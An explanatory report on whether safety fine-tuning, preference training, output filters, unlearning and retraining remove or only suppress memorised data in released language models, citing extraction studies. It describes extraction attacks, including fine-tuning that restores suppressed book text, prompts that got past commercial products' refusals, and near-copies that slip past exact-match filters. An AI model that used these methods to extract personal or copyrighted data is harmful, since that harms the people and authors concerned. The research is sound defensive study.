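# Safety fine-tuning, filters, unlearning, red-teaming and retraining as remedies for memorised data in a released AI model

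## What does it mean for a model to memorise data, and what can be changed after release?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it gathered from the web. Most of what the model produces appears nowhere in that writing, but models have reproduced newspaper articles, an author's biography and most of a best-selling novel nearly word for word. Researchers say that a model which can do this has memorised the text. Memorisation becomes a practical problem when the text is somebody's phone number, a working password, a medical record or a book under copyright.

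Before training, a developer can delete unwanted text from the data. After release, any text the model has memorised is encoded in its weights, and people are already using the model. The developer can train the model further so that it declines certain requests (safety fine-tuning), add software that checks its output (an output filter), alter the model to remove the text (unlearning), or clean the data and train the model again from scratch (retraining). Some developers also commission attacks on their own models to find out what leaks (red-teaming). How much each of these achieves depends on how the text got into the model.

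### From training text to a product

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across billions or trillions of tokens. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of the phrase "once upon a", for which "time" is the most likely continuation after training on enough fairy tales. A model can learn a street address the same way. If the address follows the same name in enough documents, the adjustments make its tokens more probable until the model outputs the whole address when given the name.

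To write an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Many commercial products sample, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

Developers first train a model at length on a large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions and good replies, and often on people's ratings of its replies, until it behaves like an assistant. This further training, called instruction tuning, changes the base model's weights only slightly, so the tuned model can retain text that the base model memorised. It can also memorise text from the later rounds of training. *The Landscape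 of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a study of code-writing models in which data memorised during fine-tuning mostly persisted through later training on human feedback, while the models memorised little of the feedback data itself.

A developer can release a model either by publishing the weights, which anyone can then download, run and alter (an open-weight model), or by offering it as a service on the developer's own servers (a hosted model). Besides the model, a service has an interface and often filters on inputs and outputs, which the developer can change without changing the weights.

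### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets such a copy from the model. Regurgitation is when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation is evidence of memorisation.

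The choice of word matters in a legal dispute. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and submitted passages in which GPT-4 had continued the paper's articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called this kind of prompting a misuse of its product. Cooper and Grimmelmann respond that the prompt alone cannot explain the output, because training had already put the article into the weights. (Whether the weights then legally count as a copy is a separate dispute.) If they are right about the mechanism, for which the evidence is strong, blocking an output leaves the memorised text in the weights.

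Their definition excludes some outputs that look like copying. When an image generator produced a recognisable Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, it was generalising, because no such picture existed for it to copy. The definition also includes memorised text that nobody has yet extracted. OpenAI had claimed that its training kept ChatGPT from outputting memorised text, but researchers at Google DeepMind then extracted more of it from ChatGPT than from any other model they tested. The model had memorised that text before anyone found a way to extract it. Extracting text therefore proves that a model memorised it, but failing to extract text is only weak evidence that the model did not.

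### Why repetition and size matter

Models memorise repeated text more readily than rare text, and large models memorise more than small ones. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that both effects are log-linear, meaning that multiplying the model's size or the number of copies of a text by a fixed factor adds a roughly constant amount of memorisation. Longer prompts had the same effect.

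Later work has mostly confirmed this. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, examined 20 models from six families whose training data is public. They tested 300,000 sequences from each kind of source, giving each model 32 tokens of its own training text and checking whether it produced the next 32 exactly. In the OLMo2 family, the model with 1 billion weights had memorised 39,219 of the sequences, the 7-billion model 60,509 and the 32-billion model 96,284. The largest model thus had 32 times as many weights as the smallest and had memorised about two and a half times as many sequences. Factors other than size also matter a great deal, since rates differed up to a hundredfold between families and reached nearly 10% in StarCoder, a family trained only on program code.

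Counts like these don't establish that repetition causes memorisation, since text that recurs often may also be simple text. To separate the two, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and other material into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and chose at random whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. More copies led to stronger memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer of them. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model could identify a missing personal detail almost every time if the tester supplied the rest of the biography.

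In these experiments, memorisation depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the whole corpus. A model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the same items less strongly than one trained on 100 billion, so a password that appears once is at more risk in a small corpus than in a large one. Memorisation also depended on when items appeared. Those seen only in the first quarter of training had faded from the finished model, while those seen only in the last quarter were easier to extract.

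Large models have an advantage partly because they can store more. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, which contain no pattern to learn and so can only be memorised. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of weights, at roughly half a bit to one bit per weight. The larger models also needed fewer exposures to each string, and models learned a fresh set of strings faster than the first. The largest one-layer model stored some new strings after a single exposure. A good password is also a patternless string, so these results suggest that a large language model might memorise passwords it sees only a few times, although the models in the study had nothing else to learn, unlike a model trained on the whole web.

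That competition from other material may explain the rest. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a small model learned a little from each rare example and then lost it, because updates from common data overwrote it before the next rare example arrived. A larger model had already fitted the common data well, so its updates from that data were weak and what it learned from the rare examples accumulated. The experiments used rare tasks, so applying the result to rare passages is an inference, but it fits the fading that Wei and colleagues saw.

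*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that models of every size tested memorised structurally complex passages less than simple ones when the training data contained few copies.

### Why one test is not enough

The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it outputs the other 50 exactly. Xiong and colleagues call text that passes this test discoverably memorised. They distinguish this from extractable memorisation, where the model outputs the text in response to a prompt that somebody could write without access to the training data. That prompt may have no visible connection with the text.

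The prefix test can overstate or understate what an outsider could extract. A developer has the training data and can test as much of it as the budget allows, but a stranger looking for a phone number seldom has the 50 tokens that preceded it. When Wei and colleagues gave their models only a person's name, the accuracy of the recovered details fell sharply. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount that the prefix test did not work on ChatGPT at all, yet an unrelated prompt still made it output training text. According to Xiong and colleagues, that attack yielded up to 150 times as much as ordinary queries.

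A plain request is sometimes enough to extract memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial products to continue novels from their opening lines. Two of the products reproduced most of a best-selling children's novel almost verbatim, without the researchers trying to get round their safeguards. But most of the experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered a tenth of the text or less.

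Chance complicates every one of these tests. Suppose that a model, given a certain prompt, outputs a particular string with probability q each time. The chance that the string fails to appear in one sample is 1 − q. The chance that it fails to appear in n independent samples is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1%, a single sample will almost certainly look clean. A thousand samples will show the string with a probability of about 63%. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turn the formula round to find how many samples give a chance p of success:

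n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

A 95% chance at the same q takes about 3,000 attempts, which anyone with a script, or the users of a product with millions of them, could easily make.

Values of q this low arise easily because q is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the string. If a model gives the right token a probability of 87% at each of 50 steps, q is about 0.1%. Greedy decoding would still produce that passage on the first attempt, since the right token is the most likely one at every step. Hayes and colleagues show the opposite case with a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, in which one token out of 50 ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the most likely token instead, and the output never returned to the passage. Sampling produced the exact passage 16.2% of the time, so a tester who relied on one greedy run would have wrongly recorded it as safe.

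Somebody with access to the model's probabilities can calculate q from a single query instead of drawing thousands of samples. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to models that fill in tokens over several steps, not strictly from left to right. But each q applies to only one prompt, and nobody can try every prompt, so Wei and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds.

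### What leaks, and what harm it does

How small q has to be depends on the text, so Hayes and colleagues decline to set a general threshold. A developer may accept a stock phrase that comes out on every second try but object strongly to personal data that comes out once in ten thousand tries.

Revealing a phone or card number even once can cause harm, but only if every digit is right. An unreliable leak is still useful to someone who collects several candidates, because they can check each one, for example by dialling a phone number.

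A live password is also useful only if the model reproduces it exactly. It opens an account, which may expose far more than the password itself, but the owner can change it, unlike other kinds of sensitive data. The string the model memorised will then no longer work. Changing the password is likely to be quicker and more certain than any work on the model.

A paraphrase of a patient record that links a name to a diagnosis discloses as much as the original wording, and the patient cannot change the medical history it reveals. Exact-match tests can miss such paraphrases. When Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of the same biographies, the models still revealed personal details. At high repetition, the larger model recalled these details better from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. They also found that a model could memorise one fact in a document but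 not another, with different results for occupations, email addresses and identifier codes, so finding no leak in one field does not show that the rest of the record is safe. Medical text often enters a model through fine-tuning on small specialised datasets, where any repetition has a large effect. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes growing use of dialogues between patients and doctors for fine-tuning, and tests the risk on about 3,000 short accounts of adverse drug events.

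For a whole book, the harm grows with how much the model reproduces. One sentence does the author little harm, but several chapters may substitute for the book, even with small errors. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured how much of each book was reproduced in long, nearly verbatim passages.

### Where a developer can act

A developer can change the training data, the weights, or the system around the model. Red-teaming finds leaks but changes none of these, so somebody still has to choose a remedy.

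*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) sorts the remedies by whether they aim at removal or suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training examples on the weights. Suppression makes an output less likely, or blocks it, but the memorised text may stay in the weights. Removal is much harder because nobody can identify the weights that hold a given example and delete them like a row in a database. The dependable method of removal is to take the example out of the training data and train a new model.

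| Remedy | Where the developer acts | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on cleaned data | Training data, then all the weights | Removal |
| Partial retraining, for models built to allow it | Training data, then some of the weights | Removal |
| Approximate unlearning | Weights | Removal, with no certainty of achieving it |
| Safety fine-tuning | Weights | Suppression |
| Output filter | Surrounding system | Suppression |

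Partial retraining saves money because the developer has arranged the original training so that each example affects only part of the model. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot add this property to an existing model.

A filter that blocks every appearance of a phone number in a model's output still leaves the number in the weights. This matters if the weights become public or a law requires the data to be deleted. Removing the number from the weights does not guarantee that the model will never output it, either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model never trained on a particular phone number may still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. If the model has learned the area code and exchange of a small town, only four digits remain, and a uniformly random guess will be right on average once in ten thousand samples.

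This is why the standard for removal is a comparison and not a score of zero. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it formally. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the exact examples whose influence has to go) and R everything in D except F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs on R give two somewhat different models. The benchmark is therefore the whole distribution of models that training on R can produce. An unlearning procedure is exact if, starting from a model trained on D, it yields models with that same distribution:

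L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

Here Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on R, and L stands for the distribution of each. A model of the second kind is the retrained reference. Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie within some chosen distance of each other, in their weights or in their behaviour. (Researchers dispute whether methods that do not aim at this comparison should go by the name of unlearning at all.)

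A developer can miss this standard by suppressing too much. A model that declines every question about a person will score perfectly on a test that counts disclosures. Yoon and colleagues observe that such a model has moved away from the retrained reference, which would have answered some of those questions using what it learned from other sources. Blanket refusal may be acceptable to a developer concerned only with disclosure, but it is not evidence that the data has gone from the model.

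The standard also depends on a complete forget set. Suppose a developer lists one web page containing a phone number but overlooks a second, differently worded page that gives the same number. The second page stays in R, so a model can meet the definition of exact unlearning and still have memorised the number.

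## Does safety fine-tuning stop a model from repeating memorised data?

Safety fine-tuning makes a model output memorised text far less often in ordinary use, but the evidence suggests that most of the text stays in the weights. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after tuning. The untuned version reproduced long stretches of published books, while the tuned version reproduced very little. When researchers trained the tuned version further on different books, it again reproduced most of the text that tuning had suppressed.

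### How developers train a model to refuse

If somebody asks a base model for a person's home address, it continues the text with whatever its weights make likely, which may be the real address if the model has memorised it. To change this, a developer collects example requests with suitable replies, including refusals of requests for things the model should withhold. Training then adjusts the weights, as in pretraining, to make the tokens of each example reply more likely. After enough examples, the model gives a high probability to the opening words of a refusal whenever a request resembles those refused in the examples.

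The fine-tuning examples don't have to mention the memorised address. They train the model to begin its reply with a refusal such as "I can't share that", which an address is unlikely to follow. If a request looks different from the examples, the model may not refuse, and the training has done little to make the address itself less likely.

Developers often add preference training, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same request. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate model to predict these judgements, then adjusts the main model so that its answers get high scores from the separate model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate model and adjusts the main model's weights directly from the marked pairs.

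To use DPO against disclosure, a developer can take a text that contains personal data as the rejected answer and the same text with the data masked as the preferred one. Suppose a hospital letter says "Mrs Keller may go home on Tuesday". The preferred version says "[NAME] may go home on Tuesday". Let x be the text that comes before, m the masked version and p the version with the personal data. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

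loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(m|x) / π₀(m|x) ) − log( π(p|x) / π₀(p|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. Each ratio shows how much more or less likely a text has become since then. The square bracket is the masked version's gain minus the original's. The constant β scales this difference, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the masked version has gained much more than the original.

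At the start, the two copies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the masked version and halves that of the original, the bracket rises to log 4, about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the change in the masked version's likelihood and the change in the name's, so training can reduce it by making the masked version more likely while the name stays nearly as likely as before. The formula also doesn't include any comparison with the retrained reference, the model that never saw the letter. Even if DPO cut a name's chance of appearing tenfold, from 50% to 5%, the name would still have about a 64% chance of appearing at least once in twenty tries.

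### Tests on names in hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with three other methods. They studied a situation that a hospital might easily create, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on records that contain patients' names, although the task never requires the model to output a name. Their largest private dataset held 26,306 German discharge summaries, from which the model learned to write follow-up plans. They also used 2,553 pathology reports and about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. To test for leaks, they gave the model the text before a name and counted the names it produced.

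The four methods work at different points:

- Differential privacy works during fine-tuning. It limits how far any one record can move the weights and adds random noise to each update, which puts a mathematical bound on the influence of a record.
- UnDial, an unlearning method, works afterwards. It lowers the scores that the model gives to chosen names and trains the model to match its own adjusted output.
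- A regularisation method, which the researchers devised themselves, alternates an UnDial-style penalty on names with ordinary fine-tuning.
- DPO also works afterwards, using masked and unmasked excerpts as described above. The researchers made 5,636 pairs from the discharge summaries.

The researchers tested UnDial and regularisation on names they had not trained against, so the results show how far the effect spreads to names that a developer failed to list.

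The table gives results on the discharge summaries for models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plan resembled the real one. The name counts come from sampling the model 32 times on each prompt.

| Method | Task score, 1B | Names output, 1B | Task score, 8B | Names output, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.52 | 82 | 0.40 | 478 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.71 | 71 | 0.74 | 226 |
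| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 91 | 0.72 | 264 |
| UnDial | 0.67 | 43 | 0.64 | 202 |
| DPO | 0.71 | 42 | 0.70 | 14 |

DPO did best in this test, especially on the larger model, where it cut the count from 226 to 14 with a modest loss of quality. It did less well when the researchers also supplied the first letter of each name. The smaller model then still output 733 names after DPO, compared with 849 without it. DPO was also less effective on the financial documents, where it reduced the count from 3,601 to 2,616 while accuracy on the task fell from 87% to 79%.

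Differential privacy did better on a different count, which included any name from the dataset, whether or not it was the right one for the prompt. Over repeated training runs of the smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average of 1,562 such names, DPO 1,343 and differential privacy 327. The DPO results varied so much between runs that its small reduction may be due to chance. On the discharge summaries, the model trained with regularisation output 2,006 names when it always chose the most likely token, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model output one. Applying DPO after differential privacy did not combine the strengths of the two.

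The first row of the table shows that the model without fine-tuning, which had never seen these private records, still output 82 names at the smaller size and 478 at the larger. Many of the names counted in the table must therefore be lucky guesses, such as common surnames that fit the context. After DPO, the 8-billion-weight model output only 14, far fewer than the model without fine-tuning, so it had apparently learned to avoid names in general. A hospital may welcome that, but it is what one would expect from suppression, and it is weak evidence about whether the patients' names are still in the weights. Szep and colleagues conclude that no method eliminated leakage.

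In a second study, *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) invented 100 private identifiers and added DPO preference pairs in which the rejected answer disclosed one of them. They then measured the average log-probability per token that a 2-billion-weight model gave to the hidden part of each identifier. It fell from −7.3 to between −11.8 and −31.9, depending on how many pairs they added. But they tested only identifiers that appeared in the rejected answers, and the comparison model had never seen any of them. The experiment shows that DPO lowers the probability of strings that a developer names, but it didn't test strings that the developer has overlooked. The researchers do not present the method as a defence against extraction.

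### Training against copying in general

A developer can list the names in a hospital dataset but seldom knows everything that a model memorised from the web. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, therefore tried to reduce verbatim copying of any kind. They searched a million web documents for passages that the model could continue almost exactly and kept the 16,000 with the closest matches. A larger model paraphrased each passage. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the first model to prefer each paraphrase to the original passage.

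They tested the result on web and book passages that they had not used in training. The table shows how often an 8-billion-weight model reproduced more than half of the true continuation, in order. The last column shows how often it did so when asked for the opening of a public-domain book or poem, which a user may legitimately want. The last two rows are for a single model. The researchers trained it to follow an instruction that either permits or forbids copying, and mixed some general preference data into the training.

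| Model | Web passages | Book passages | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4% | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Instruction-tuned | 19.9% | 1.2% | 28.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, then ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO with instruction, copying forbidden | 7.6% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO with instruction, copying permitted | 16.1% | 0.4% | 27.5% |

Most of the improvement on books came from ordinary instruction tuning, which was not specifically designed to prevent copying. ParaPO reduced copying further, including from passages not used in its training. By contrast, two unlearning methods applied to the book passages in the base model reduced copying from those books almost to zero, but reduced copying from the web only from 33.4% to about 28%.

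A drawback of ParaPO was that the model could seldom recite a poem on request. Applying it directly to the base model also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, from 64.0 to 61.2, and mathematics, from 58.0 to 53.5. Mixing in general preference data recovered part of the loss.

The version with the instruction is also good evidence that training did not remove the quotations. The same weights recalled 27.5% of them when the instruction permitted copying and 10.5% when it forbade copying. No instruction could have brought the quotations back if training had removed them. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the model keeps the verbatim text and learns when to withhold it.

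ParaPO has a further weakness for personal data. It trains a model to prefer paraphrases that keep the meaning of the memorised text, so the model could reword a patient's record and still disclose the diagnosis. The researchers note that the method does not address such non-literal memorisation. They also found that training reduced eleven-word matches much more than five-word matches, and they suspect that the model starts to repeat a memorised passage and then departs from it. If so, it may give out a whole phone number before it departs from the passage.

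### Reproducing books after further training

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when somebody trains the protected model again, which neither of the earlier sets of experiments shows. Their study used 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and three aligned models, meaning models that had already been through safety fine-tuning: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned each model on a creative-writing task built from published fiction or essays. Then they gave it descriptions of passages from books that were not in this fine-tuning data and compared its output with the real text.

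Their main measure, book memorisation coverage, is the percentage of a book's words that the outputs reproduce in runs of five or more consecutive words. The researchers compared every output with the whole book and marked the matching runs. They removed any five-word stretch that was also in the prompt, since the model could have copied it from there. They then pooled the marks from all the outputs and divided the number of marked words by the number of words in the book.

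That was the average for GPT-4o before further training, and no matching run was longer than 26 words. Even this small overlap may include no memorised text. When the researchers scored fine-tuned models' outputs for one book against an unrelated book, average coverage was 11.1%. Comparing two unrelated books directly gave only 0.9%, but the measure pools 100 outputs for every passage, and that much text will match many short phrases by accident.

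Fine-tuning the three models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone greatly increased their coverage of books by 32 other authors, to an average of 48.5%. For a few books, coverage reached 85–90%, and single runs of matching text exceeded 460 words. On Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3% to 72.3%, and its longest run grew from 18 words to 425.

To find out whether any further training would do this, the researchers repeated the experiment on *The Handmaid's Tale* with two other sets of training data. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had about the same effect as Murakami's. Short synthetic stories, used in the same number and format, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs, so the writing task alone was not enough. Liu and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that the novels reactivated what the models had memorised in pretraining, since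 Woolf's and Murakami's books were probably in the pretraining data and the synthetic stories were not. However, this comparison used only one test book. The synthetic stories may also have taught a plainer style, which would lower the number of short matches but cannot easily explain the reproduction of 425 consecutive words of Atwood.

### One model at three stages

Outsiders can't see how much memorised text GPT-4o's base model would have reproduced. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B are both public, so they can be compared. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the same books each version reproduced, then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on Murakami's writing and measured again.

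| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of the test books |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The base model reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to near chance, but further training on one novelist's work restored most of it. A developer who tested only the instruction-tuned version might have concluded that the problem was solved.

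The text the model reproduced must already have been in the weights of the instruction-tuned model, because the Murakami data could not have supplied it. The further training on that data was entirely in English, yet two of the test books were French novels, and they showed the same pattern as the others.

Comparison with a hypothetical model retrained without these books leads to the same answer. Fine-tuning that model on Murakami would make its prose more literary and might add some short matches, but it could not produce the books themselves, and its coverage should stay near chance. If instruction tuning had removed the books, the instruction-tuned model would have responded to fine-tuning in the same way. Instead, its coverage rose to several times chance, so instruction tuning had suppressed the text without removing it.

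This experiment tested Meta's general tuning, which covers every kind of behaviour and did not target these books. It doesn't prove that a method aimed at particular passages would be as easy to reverse. But most released models have had this kind of general tuning, and the ParaPO model with its permit-or-forbid instruction suggests that targeted training can also leave memorised text in the model.

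A company might weaken the suppression without knowing it, for example by fine-tuning a model on public-domain fiction to build a writing assistant. Liu and colleagues also found that the further-trained models often produced passages other than the one described in the prompt. They cite two studies in which fine-tuning on data containing personal information had a similar effect.

### How much came back is in dispute

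*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that the 85–90% figures are invalid. Cooper co-wrote several of the main studies of memorised books and does not doubt that models memorise them. The figures count five-word matches, which can occur by accident, whereas researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, to call it extraction. The measure also pools matches from about a hundred times as much generated text as there is in the book, and a single accidental match counts every occurrence of that phrase in the book as matched.

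Cooper's other main objection is that the prompts may have revealed part of the text that the model was supposed to recall, because the descriptions followed each passage in order and often used the author's own phrases. Removing five-word overlaps would not catch subtler hints.

The first objection is strong. By the researchers' breakdown, 76.6% of the covered words in the Murakami experiment were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so runs long enough to meet the usual standard made up less than 3% of a typical book. The share was much higher for a few books. For GPT-4o, runs of 50 words or more made up 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

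The evidence on the prompts is mixed. Cooper says the paper lacks negative controls, but one version includes a comparison with unrelated books. That comparison shows that chance alone does not produce coverage near 50%, but it does not test for hints in the prompt, because the outputs came from descriptions of a different book. The researchers also checked whether descriptions closer to the original led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation. This is stronger evidence of memorisation for the long matches than for the short ones, which make up most of the coverage. All the test books came out before the models' training ended, so a cleaner test would use books published afterwards.

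The dispute is about how much memorised text was extracted. Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out text memorised earlier. Cooper also describes an experiment in which a colleague, Javier Rando, fine-tuned ChatGPT and obtained pieces of *New York Times* articles, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. The case for suppression therefore does not depend on the five-word measure, although the Llama percentages do, so 80.3% is not the share of a book that a person could read as continuous text. Some books were barely reproduced. For *Human Acts* by Han Kang, GPT-4o's longest run after further training was 15 words.

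### What ordinary users see

Safety fine-tuning can work well when someone simply uses an aligned model. When Liu and colleagues described passages from books, GPT-4o wrote its own versions, which overlapped with the books no more than expected by chance. In the ParaPO experiments, instruction tuning reduced copying from books by more than 90%, while the model improved at most other things. Developers don't need a complete list of memorised text to get this benefit, and they usually do the tuning anyway.

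The effort needed to reverse the suppression also matters. Somebody has to fine-tune the model, generate a great deal of text and know what to look for. Cooper criticises the paper for not reporting what this cost, because a method that costs more than the book is a poor substitute for buying it. That argument is weaker for personal data, where one short disclosure can cause harm and there may be no lawful copy for sale.

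But the results for GPT-4o come from one kind of request, and other requests have succeeded against aligned models without any further training. Researchers used prompts alone to extract training text from ChatGPT in 2023, and Ahmed and colleagues did the same with the four commercial products they tested. Two of the products complied at once. The other two at first declined to continue a novel, but after the researchers got past those refusals, one reproduced nearly all of it and the other stopped after the first chapter.

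All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer models, which may refuse more reliably but may also have memorised more. The remaining risk also depends on which services the developer offers. OpenAI and Google both offered fine-tuning for the models that Liu and colleagues tested, so customers could change the weights without downloading them. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw that service or check the fine-tuned models' output. Some of Gemini's coverage figures were lower because Google's output filter blocked text after the model had generated it.

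## How much do output filters catch?

Output filters catch nearly all exact copies of text that the developer has listed. They catch fewer near-copies, and they miss sensitive data that is neither on a list nor in a recognisable format.

A filter checks the model's output, so unlike refusal training it does not depend on how the user words a request. The developer can also add an entry to the filter in minutes, without further training, but the filter only suppresses memorised text and does not remove it from the model.

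### Comparing code with an index

In June 2022, GitHub began letting users of Copilot, its code-suggestion assistant, block any suggestion with 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to its *Preview* (2022). GitHub's documentation says Copilot now compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on the site. If the user has chosen "Block", most Copilot products hide matches and near matches. Otherwise Copilot shows the code with a link to its source.

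The index leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can miss new code and code from repositories deleted before the last refresh. Deleted code is a particular problem because an owner may have deleted a repository because it contained a password, which the model may already have memorised. A filter with a 150-character threshold would miss the password anyway, unless the model also copied the code around it.

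GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. That figure describes ordinary use and does not show how many copies the filter misses.

In 2026 the Block setting still does not cover every Copilot product. GitHub's announcement *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (February 2026) describes an agent that writes code in the background without supervision. Even when a user has selected Block, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in a log, with a link to the original. This helps a programmer check the licence but doesn't prevent disclosure.

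### Blocking one token at a time

A filter that checks finished text may leave the user with no answer, because a model that gives a memorised passage a very high probability may produce it again on each new attempt. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with MemFree, a filter that works while the model is writing. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. For example, if one of these sequences ends in "Mill Lane" and the model has written everything up to and including "Mill", it cannot choose "Lane" and may write "Mill Road" instead.

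This check has to be fast, and the training data is far too large to search at every token. MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which sequences are on a list without storing their text. It has a long row of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions. A hash function turns any input into a number, and always gives the same number for the same input. To add a sequence, the program runs each hash function on it and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To check a sequence, the program runs the same functions and reads the bits at those positions. If any bit is 0, the sequence is not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, although other entries may have set those bits by coincidence.

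A Bloom filter therefore never misses a listed sequence but sometimes raises a false alarm. With b bits for each listed sequence, and the best number of hash functions (about 0.7 × b), the chance of a false alarm on one check is

f = e^(−b × (ln 2)²)

A filter that stores a billion sequences at 10 bits each takes up 1.25 GB, and its false-alarm rate, f, is about 0.8%. A 500-token answer needs about 500 checks, so it will produce about four false alarms.

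| Bits per sequence | Size for a billion sequences | False alarms per check | False alarms in a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 GB | 0.8% | About 4 |
| 20 | 2.5 GB | 0.007% | About 1 in every 30 answers |
| 30 | 3.75 GB | 0.00006% | About 1 in every 3,600 answers |

Under MemFree, a false alarm usually does little harm because the model uses a different word. A filter that stopped the whole answer at the first match would need more than 10 bits per sequence, because at 10 bits it would wrongly stop about 98% of 500-token answers.

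Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public 800 GB collection of text called the Pile. To save space, they listed only the ten-token sequences that occurred at least ten times, since models memorise repeated text most readily. The filter took up 1.6 GB, instead of the 40.5 GB needed to list every sequence. It reduced the number of test passages that the 6-billion-weight model reproduced exactly from more than 12,000 to four, and those four had occurred too rarely to be on the list. Ten thousand checks took about a twentieth of a second on one processor core.

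MemFree also blocks long phrases that have legitimate uses. To estimate the worst case, the researchers searched the reference answers of standard tests for sequences on its blocklist. In a test on summarising US bills, 88.6% of the answers contained at least one, often part of the name of a law, so a model might be unable to write "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974" in full. In one Russian test the figure was 99.6%, because GPT-Neo splits non-English words into many tokens and ten tokens may cover only a few words. The researchers suggest leaving acceptable material, such as legal documents, off the list.

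### How copies get past an exact match

MemFree stopped nearly all exact copies, but many of the altered outputs were still recognisable. Most needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens. When MemFree blocked a word, the model sometimes misspelled it ("Wildife" for "Wildlife") or changed it from singular to plural, and then continued the copied text. In one case MemFree forced the model to change the form of a web link, but the model still printed an email address.

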